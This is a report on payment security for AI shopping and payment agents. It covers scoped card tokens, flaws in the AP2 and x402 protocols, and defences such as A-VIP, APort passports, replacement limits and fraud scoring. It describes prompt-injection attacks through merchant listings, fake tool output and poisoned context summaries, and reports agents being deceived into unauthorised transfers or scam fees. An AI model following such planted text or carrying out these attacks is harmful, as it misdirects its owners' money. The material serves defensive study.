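A merchant-scoped token works for only one merchant, so a thief can do much less with it than with a stolen card number, which may work at any shop that accepts the card. In Adyen's example, the agent's platform sends the card details to Adyen and receives a token limited to one merchant account, one checkout session and 25 dollars, with an expiry date. The platform gives this token to the merchant, which uses it to charge the card through Adyen.

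A thief who copied the token from a log could not spend it at another shop. A payment request also needs the merchant's Adyen access key, so the thief would have to obtain that key or get the merchant to make the charge. The token does not reveal the card number.

These limits protect less against the permitted merchant or an intruder in its systems. If the order costs 18 dollars and the token allows 25, the merchant could charge the extra seven. Adyen can check the charge against the maximum, but the token does not contain the cart or its total. An AP2 payment mandate names an exact amount and includes a hash of the order, so a processor that checks both can detect the overcharge.

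Tying a payment to a checkout session is also weaker than tying it to a hash of the order. The merchant sends the session's identifier to Adyen with the charge, so it can send the right identifier even after changing the goods. Someone who took over the buyer's session might change the delivery address and receive the goods, while the payment still went to the permitted merchant.

The platform must mark the token "one_time", but Adyen's documentation does not say whether Adyen refuses a second charge, or whether the maximum applies to each charge or to their total. The sample payment request uses a label for irregular charges to a stored card, but that does not prove that the token can be reused. A platform should test this before treating 25 dollars as its greatest possible loss, because three charges could cost 75 dollars if Adyen accepted them and applied the maximum to each one separately.

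If the platform reuses an idempotency key when requesting a token, Adyen returns the original token if the request's contents are the same and an error if they have changed. This prevents a legitimate retry from creating two tokens, but the merchant uses a separate key when it charges the card.

Strictly single-use tokens can also cause trouble for honest merchants. A shop that sends an order in two parcels may want to charge for each when it ships, but a single-use token would block the second charge. A limit on the total amount would allow both charges and still cap the loss, but the processor would have to track how much had already been charged.

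A card token cannot correct a choice of merchant made before Adyen issued the token. If false text leads the agent to a hostile shop, Adyen will issue a token that works only at that shop.

### Who has to fix a flaw?

The same failure can come from a protocol's rules, from one piece of software or from the way a company uses that software. The source determines who has to fix it and how many systems the fix will reach. Several cases from the x402 and AP2 research show this range.

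| Flaw | Where it lies | Who has to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| x402's signature does not cover the item | Specification | x402's maintainers, then wallets and sellers |
| AP2 only permits payment companies to reject overlapping mandates | Specification | The FIDO working groups, though a provider can adopt a stricter rule now |
| Coinbase's Flask code skipped settlement when a server redirected the buyer | Library | Coinbase, then every seller that uses the code |
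| An AP2 sample agent set no payment limits | Sample code | AP2's maintainers, and every developer who copied it |
| A seller delivers before settlement although its software can wait | Deployment | The seller |
| A credential provider does not record which merchant a token belongs to | Deployment | The provider |

Repeating an attack on another implementation of the same specification can help locate the flaw. If the attack succeeds on both, the specification may allow it. If it succeeds on only one, that implementation's code is the more likely cause. If the same code is vulnerable under one setting but not another, the operator can fix its own system by changing the setting, though the library's maintainers should also ask why the unsafe setting exists.

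This test can mislead when developers independently make the same mistake. It is also inconclusive when a specification assigns a check to libraries, as x402 does for matching a payment to an item. Coinbase's Java code attempted this check but relied on an unsigned name. Better library code could have added a reliable record on the seller's side, but including the item in the signature requires changing the protocol.

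A library can also differ from its specification without creating a vulnerability. The r402 documentation on Docs.rs lists a transfer method that x402 defines but r402 does not support. The library rejects payments that use this method with an error, so some buyers cannot pay, but the seller does not accept a payment that its software cannot check.

Fixes to a specification take longest to reach users because buyers, sellers and payment companies all have to adopt them. Until they do, systems may still accept the old version. FARIGATE, a third-party verifier, states the exact AP2 release it implements and tells users to review it when v0.3 appears. A firm that buys such a product can then check whether a newly reported flaw affects the version it uses.

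Fixing a library can reach many companies through one update, but it won't fix copies of the code that developers have changed. Fixing one deployment protects only that operator's customers. A new AP2 specification would not fix a credential provider that gives one shop's token to another shop, as the one in Aviv and colleagues' testbed did.

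## Do these controls hold when the agent itself is deceived or compromised?

Binding proves that the payment a bank or blockchain carries out is the one somebody authorised, but not that the payer wanted it. If a false invoice persuades the firm's agent to authorise another 150.00 EUR to vendor-441, the payee, amount and rail all match the authorisation, and a settlement point that checks them correctly will send the money.

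*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates the obligation to write a policy that captures what the user permits from the obligation to enforce that policy in software. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which measures how ready merchants' websites are for shopping agents, applies this distinction to payment mandates. A mandate is strong evidence for the facts it contains, but it doesn't show that the signed cart matched the person's request.

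A deceived agent still works for its owner but acts on false information. A compromised agent is under an attacker's control and will submit any request the attacker chooses. A defence against deception may depend on the agent's own software, which an attacker who controls the agent can change.

### Where the limits come from

An authorisation can be wrong from the moment software writes it. When an agent's conversation grows too long, the software around the model often replaces it with a summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tested having software write the policy for later payments from that summary. The user had stated which account to pay, but the agent had also read a notice containing an attacker's account, and the summary listed both.

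Policies written from the summary permitted payments to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while policies written from the user's own words never did. In a follow-up with 80 runs, the agent completed a transfer to the attacker 33 times under the policy written from the summary. Under the policy written from the user's words, it tried 34 times, and the check blocked every attempt. The agent was deceived about equally often under both policies, so the difference in completed transfers came from the source of the policy.

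The same principle would have stopped the attack in which a 50-dollar camera got an 80-dollar maximum. Aviv and colleagues recommend letting a merchant's catalogue report a price but never justify a higher maximum. The trusted surface should show the exact maximum, clearly indicate when no payee restriction exists, and refuse to sign a maximum above the user's own limit. To make that comparison, the trusted surface must receive the user's limit without the agent interpreting it first.

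Agents can also misread a clear limit. *ScamWorld* (2026), a test environment that exposes web agents to fraudulent sites, found that agents went ahead after voicing a concern in 328 of 1,433 payment episodes (23 per cent), but in only 3 of 360 episodes involving credentials, card details or access to a wallet. One agent decided to pay a 200-rouble activation fee to release a withdrawal of 100 roubles.

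Most of the deceived agents that had voiced a concern gave the user's request as their reason for continuing. Some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees or payments to private individuals, while other agents read the same kind of request as a restriction and stopped. The agents' own explanations may not be the real causes, and episodes with an explicit budget did not clearly end in payment more often.

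### Checking a shopping agent's decision

Louck and colleagues, who steered AP2's sample agents with text in merchants' listings, also built a defence called A-VIP. Its main checks use ordinary code and compare the purchase with records made earlier, so rewording the hostile text does not help an attacker get past them. Each of the three attacks meets a different check:

- **Fetching another user's payment details.** A-VIP takes away the agent's ability to name an account. The agent sends a session number, and the credential provider looks up who is logged in. It returns a single-use token tied to that session, cart and merchant.
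- **Altering the cart.** A-VIP saves each listing as the merchant displayed it. The signed cart must then match the saved products, prices and currency, the requested quantity and the sum of its lines. The payee must be the merchant that displayed the product.
- **Steering the choice with a false claim.** The cart matches the listing, so A-VIP looks at the price. If a cheaper product would also have met the request and the user set no budget, it asks the user to confirm.

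The researchers ran the attacks against AP2's unmodified v0.2 reference software, using the sample agent for purchases made while the owner is present. The main test set contained 390 attacks and 1,050 honest cases. They refined the wording of the attacks over three rounds against the undefended agent, without changing the defence. In the first round, attempts to fetch another user's details succeeded only 32 per cent of the time, and attempts to alter the cart 14 per cent. The rates in the table come from the last round, so they apply to an attacker who has had the chance to practise.

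| Attack | Success without A-VIP | Result with A-VIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch another user's payment details | 90% | Prevented by the design, which an automated check of a small model confirmed |
| Alter the cart | 56% | All seven kinds of alteration rejected |
| Make a false claim about a product | 73.3% | None of 68 steered carts rejected; all 68 sent to the user for confirmation |

In the last row, A-VIP flagged all 68 carts because every promoted product cost more than the alternative, which is the condition the rule checks. The test did not measure how many users would read the warning and refuse. The rule would miss a product promoted at the lowest price, or an unwanted accessory sold as part of a single item.

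This protection also means extra prompts for honest customers. The researchers tested 24 requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. A-VIP asked for confirmation on all 16 that stated no budget and on none of the 8 that did. They recommend stating a budget to avoid these prompts, but this also removes the warning for steered purchases below that budget. If a user allows $150 for shoes and a false claim moves the agent from a $90 pair to a $140 pair, A-VIP treats the budget as approval.

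AP2's own limits also caught many manipulated purchases when the researchers set them. They applied a list of allowed payees and a price ceiling to the results of further attacks on 27 models. The list rejected all 634 redirected payments, and the ceiling rejected all 534 inflated prices. Neither caught the 597 carts with an added item, because the total had not changed. A-VIP's comparison with the displayed listing covers this case.

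A-VIP also includes a scanner for suspicious text, but only as a secondary layer. In tests where a language model used the scanner's verdicts to rewrite its attacks, 79 per cent of the instructions to alter the cart got past the scanner, as did 17 per cent of the instructions to fetch another user's details. Google's consumer assistant had a similar weakness. It rejected a false product claim in all eight trials when the user pasted it into the chat, but followed the same claim in all twelve trials when it read it on a web page.

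The defence assumes that the user, the shopping agent, the credential provider and the merchant's payment processor are honest, and that only merchants' text is hostile. It therefore protects a deceived agent but not a compromised one. The shopping agent's software saves the listings that A-VIP later compares with the cart, so an attacker who controlled that software could save a false listing to match a false cart.

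### A fixed check before the money moves

In a larger experiment, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested a check that ignores the agent's reasoning. Between March and August 2026, members of the public competed for prizes totalling 6,500 dollars by trying to persuade a payment agent at a simulated bank to send money it should not send. The usable data covered 4,371 attempts across 1,128 sessions.

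Uchibeke then replayed those attempts on 14 models from eight companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Some replays used only the attacker's last message, and others used the whole conversation. In one arrangement, the bank carried out every transfer the model requested. In the other, ordinary code first compared each transfer with a list of permissions called an Open Agent Passport. Each model had the same instructions and payment tool in both arrangements.

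The passports set five policy levels. The table shows the share of runs in which the model requested a transfer and the number in which money went somewhere the policy did not allow.

| Level and policy | Runs with a transfer request, model alone | Forbidden payments, model alone | Forbidden payments, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: any recipient, up to $50,000 | 10.9% | None possible by recipient | None possible by recipient |
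| 2: three approved recipients, up to $2,500 | 3.0% | 114 or 115 of 25,901 (0.44%) | 0 |
| 3: one approved recipient, up to $500 | 0.1% | 0 or 1 of 15,969 | 0 |
| 4: one approved recipient, up to $1,000, with an audit code | 79.4% | 25 of 34,972 (0.07%) | 0 |
| 5: no payments at all | 25.3% | 5,362 of 22,320 (24.0%) | 0 of 20,109 |

Based on the published totals, one forbidden payment could belong to either Level 2 or Level 3. Across Levels 2 to 4, the models alone made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 runs, and the check let none through in 69,297 runs.

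Level 5 was far less dangerous than its 24 per cent figure suggests. Its instructions told the model to call the transfer tool and promised that a guard would intercept the call. When Uchibeke removed the guard, the payments went through. The figure therefore measures how often models made a transfer under those instructions, not how well attackers persuaded them. With the check, the figure was zero, as expected, because the passport permitted no payments.

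At Level 2, nearly all the forbidden payments came from attackers faking output from the bank's verification tool to say that it had approved the recipient. With the full conversation replayed, this led to 111 forbidden payments in 1,441 runs and worked on seven of the 14 models. The check blocked the attack every time in 1,234 runs because it compared the actual recipient with the list and did not use the conversation.

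The 140 forbidden payments came from 24 of 790 sessions, and one session accounted for 67 of them. A different group of attackers might have found more or fewer tricks, so the rate for models alone is uncertain. Uchibeke puts the upper limit on the check's failure rate at 0.38 per cent of sessions, after allowing for repeated runs of the same session.

The check got its result of zero while allowing nearly all transfer requests. At Levels 2 to 4, it evaluated 25,640 requests and refused 187, of which 148 named a forbidden recipient. The other 25,453 complied with the policy and went ahead. Every conversation in the test came from an attack, though, so the experiment can't show how often the check would block an honest payment.

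An earlier report, *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In the live contest it describes, attackers succeeded 74.6 per cent of the time under a permissive policy and never in 879 attempts under a restrictive one, but the attackers changed along with the policy. The replay compared 68,970 pairs of runs with the same attack on the same model. There were 105 forbidden payments without the check and none with it.

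Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, the company that develops the check, and also designed, ran and analysed the benchmark. Some features of the study limit the effect of this conflict of interest. The main result is a count of the transfers that the simulated bank carried out, so nobody had to judge whether an attack succeeded. Uchibeke also released the results of the runs, so other researchers can check the count.

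The results still warrant caution. A planned human review of about 300 runs did not take place, and the software tested at Level 4 also required a code that the published version of the policy does not enforce. The zero at that level therefore applies to the stricter software.

### What a correct check has to allow

At Level 4, about four in five attempts led to a transfer request, and most of those requests ended in a payment. The people making the attempts were trying to extract money, but almost all of it went to the approved recipient in a form the policy allowed. A check that compares payments with a policy has no basis for refusing such payments. Uchibeke did not try to establish which of them a real owner would have wanted.

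For the firm, a check limited to approved payees, amounts and rails would have to let through:

- a false invoice from vendor-441 that stays within the limits
- a payment to the wrong approved supplier
- an overpriced purchase below the spending cap
- a payment to a criminal whom a deceived employee has added to the approved list

A more detailed policy can catch some of these. If it also requires the invoice to match a purchase order, a false invoice without a matching order is rejected. The firm then has to keep accurate purchase orders outside the agent's control.

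Uchibeke also assumes that the software running the agent is uncompromised and performs the check before every tool call. An attacker who controls that software could skip the check, but a check at the settlement point would prevent this.

### Mixing valid payments from different plans

A compromised agent can cause losses even when every payment it submits exactly matches one the firm approved. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies batches of payments in which some recipients may change after approval. Each payment is valid by itself, but an attacker can combine payments that were never meant to go together.

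In their example, an agent must make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. Before leaving, the payer approves an original recipient and one alternative for each payment, and allows at most one recipient to change. The agent therefore holds authority for eight possible payments and five complete plans: no change, or a change to any one of the four.

The payer later decides that only the recipient of the 12-unit payment should change. The payments fall due before the settlement point can verify that decision. An attacker who controls the agent uses the time before verification to send as much money as possible to the wrong recipients. The result depends on how the settlement point enforces the rule about changes.

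| Payment | Correct recipient | Attack under a 12-unit cap on replacements | Attack under a limit of one replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units | Alternative | Original (wrong) | Original (wrong) |
| 4 units | Original | Alternative (wrong) | Alternative (wrong) |
| 4 units | Original | Alternative (wrong) | Original |
| 4 units | Original | Alternative (wrong) | Original |
| Wrong payments in total | | 24 units | 16 units |

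A cap on the amount paid to alternative recipients must be at least 12 units, or it would block the approved change to the largest payment. But a 12-unit cap also allows all three of the smaller alternatives. A limit of one replacement, whatever its size, stops two of them.

#### Why nothing can do better than 16

In the attack that sends 16 units wrongly, the agent pays the original recipients of the first, third and fourth payments and the alternative recipient of the second. This combination is one of the five plans the payer approved. If the payer had decided to change the second recipient, an honest agent would have submitted the same requests.

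The settlement point has the same requests, signatures and balances to check whether it is dealing with the honest agent or the attacker. It must accept the honest agent's requests, so it must also accept the attacker's. Without better information, any settlement point that can complete all five plans on time therefore allows at least 16 wrong units. Deciding at random does not help, because it would sometimes block the honest agent.

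Zheng and colleagues generalise this to batches in which up to *q* recipients may change. A wrong payment is either to an original recipient whom the payer has replaced, or to an alternative whom the payer did not choose. There are at most *q* payments of the first kind, because the true plan contains at most *q* changes. There are at most *q* of the second, because the settlement point counts them. If changing a recipient leaves the amount the same and the batch has at least 2*q* payments, then:

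`smallest possible worst case = sum of the 2q largest payments`

In the example, *q* is 1 and the two largest payments, 12 and 4, total 16. An attacker can always reach this total by submitting another approved plan, so limiting the number of replacements is the best available control under these conditions.

#### How much the limit saves

The researchers calculated how much a limit on the number of replacements reduces the worst case, compared with the tightest workable cap on the replacements' total amount. They took amounts from simulated bank transactions and an existing catalogue of test payments, and created the recipients and permitted changes themselves.

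| Payments and permitted changes | Reduction in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Simulated bank amounts, batches of 16 to 64, a quarter may change | 16.23% to 16.88% |
| Test catalogue, batches of 16 to 64, a quarter may change | 10.12% to 12.52% |
| Simulated bank amounts, batches of 64, one may change | 1.32% |
| Original payment sequences from the test catalogue, one may change | 2.69% |

In the last row, 474 of the 760 sequences showed no gain. Both controls also give the same result when all payments are equal, or when at least half of them may change. For the batch of 12, 4, 4 and 4, the worst case falls by a third, the largest reduction possible with four payments and one change, but most batches would gain less.

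Both controls completed all 37 approved plans, and the limit on replacements cut the worst wrong total by 13.74 per cent. That figure compares calculated worst cases, not losses from real attacks. The researchers also ran one batch of eight payments through existing MetaMask software for delegating payments on a blockchain. The test used test money on a local system and showed that existing software can enforce such a limit.

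#### When the firm can avoid the problem

If the settlement point can verify the current plan before paying, the worst case falls to zero under the same assumptions. The firm should therefore hold every payment that can wait for that confirmation and use the limit on replacements only for the rest. A correctly set manual counter protects as well as ActWithin, whose main contribution is the proof that no method can do better without more information.

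Like a consume-once record, the counter must cover every payment route, and it must not reset when the firm reissues the agent's credentials. An attacker can also use up the permitted replacement before an honest request arrives. Zheng and colleagues limit how much money is misdirected but do not guarantee that correct payments will still go through after an attack.

The researchers did not test the method with AP2. AP2's rule against overlapping mandates may prevent an agent from holding several usable alternatives at once, which would avoid the problem. A firm that lets agents make large batches of payments would have to check whether the rule has this effect in its own system.

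Other policies have a similar weakness when software checks one action at a time. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that an agent's disclosures of private data can each pass a check but together break a policy. It also proves that no check on single actions can catch these combinations without sometimes blocking a permitted disclosure.

### Fraud detection as another layer

When a payment satisfies every rule, unusual behaviour may be the only sign of trouble. A supplier might charge twice its normal amount, or an agent that buys office goods by day might start buying gift cards at night. Banks already use machine learning to score card payments for such signs.

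*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) adapts this approach to agents. Ogunsusi, who manages fraud risk at American Express, combined a fraud score with fixed rules about the agent's identity, spending limit and permitted activities. The system approves each payment, rejects it or sends it to a person for review.

The test used a public set of about 1.3 million synthetic card payments, to which Ogunsusi added 1,422 simulated agents and 12,317 attack transactions. The system detected every simulated misuse of delegated authority and every purchase outside an agent's permitted scope. It also detected more than 99 per cent of impersonated agents and of agents that behaved abnormally.

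The system detected only 72.27 per cent of the transactions by compromised agents and approved 27.29 per cent without review. Those agents had valid credentials and could stay within their limits, so the fixed rules helped less. The perfect scores for the other attacks are less impressive than they look, because a simulated agent that exceeds its scope breaks a rule the system checks directly.

Most of the improvement came from ordinary customer history. Ogunsusi measured the improvement with the F1-score, which combines missed frauds and false alarms into one figure out of 100. Adding past spending, timing and merchants raised the score from 52.12 to 67.49. Adding information about the agents raised it only to 69.46. A bank could get much of the benefit from data it already holds.

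#### False alarms and missed frauds

The full system escalated 1.03 per cent of legitimate payments, either reviewing or rejecting them. Because legitimate payments vastly outnumber fraudulent ones, even this small rate meant roughly 2,700 legitimate payments escalated across the 259,335 tested, against just under 1,000 frauds. The study does not make clear whether this figure counts simulated attacks on originally honest payments as legitimate. If it does, honest customers faced fewer false alarms than it suggests.

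An earlier test of the fraud score alone gives a cleaner comparison. The score caught 1,429 frauds, missed 72 and raised 720 false alarms, so about one alarm in three was false. The full system missed a larger share, automatically approving 34.91 per cent of fraudulent payments, though the ones it escalated made up 82.66 per cent of their total value.

These rates could be considerably different with real agents. The simulation used preset behavior for normal and compromised agents, and its attackers did not adapt to the detector. A real attacker who controlled the firm's agent could study past payments to vendor-441 and send a false one for a similar amount at a similar time.

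#### A second test, with weaker results

In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested fraud detection on 20 kinds of loss and found much larger gaps. Both work at Gordon AI, whose payment records supplied the prices and failure rates for their synthetic traffic. They set the detector's thresholds using only honest traffic, aiming to flag no more than 10 per cent of it, and then measured how much fraud the detector caught.

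| Type of session | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Honest sessions | 6.5% |
| Replay with a reused idempotency key | 96% |
| Payment over the agent's limit | 90% |
| Payee substitution | 6% |
| Seller charges more than its quoted price | 3% |

The detector did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds, including the last two in the table. Honest prices in this traffic varied so much that most overcharges fell within the normal range. With only about 30 sessions of each kind, the individual rates could be off by up to 19 percentage points, but even then most payee substitution would go undetected. The firm should rely on approved accounts to catch a changed payee and treat a fraud score as a backup.

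Cost also limits this layer. The median payment in Gordon AI's records was 0.7 US cents, and the researchers assumed a human review costs one dollar, about 143 times as much. In their model, the detector is worthwhile only when the median payment exceeds about five cents, because below that it costs more to run than the payments it protects.

Reviewing a doubtful 150.00 EUR invoice therefore makes sense, but reviewing individual x402 purchases usually doesn't. For those, Srivastava and Paul suggest that a person examine the agent once enough warnings have built up, but by then the earlier payments will have settled irreversibly.
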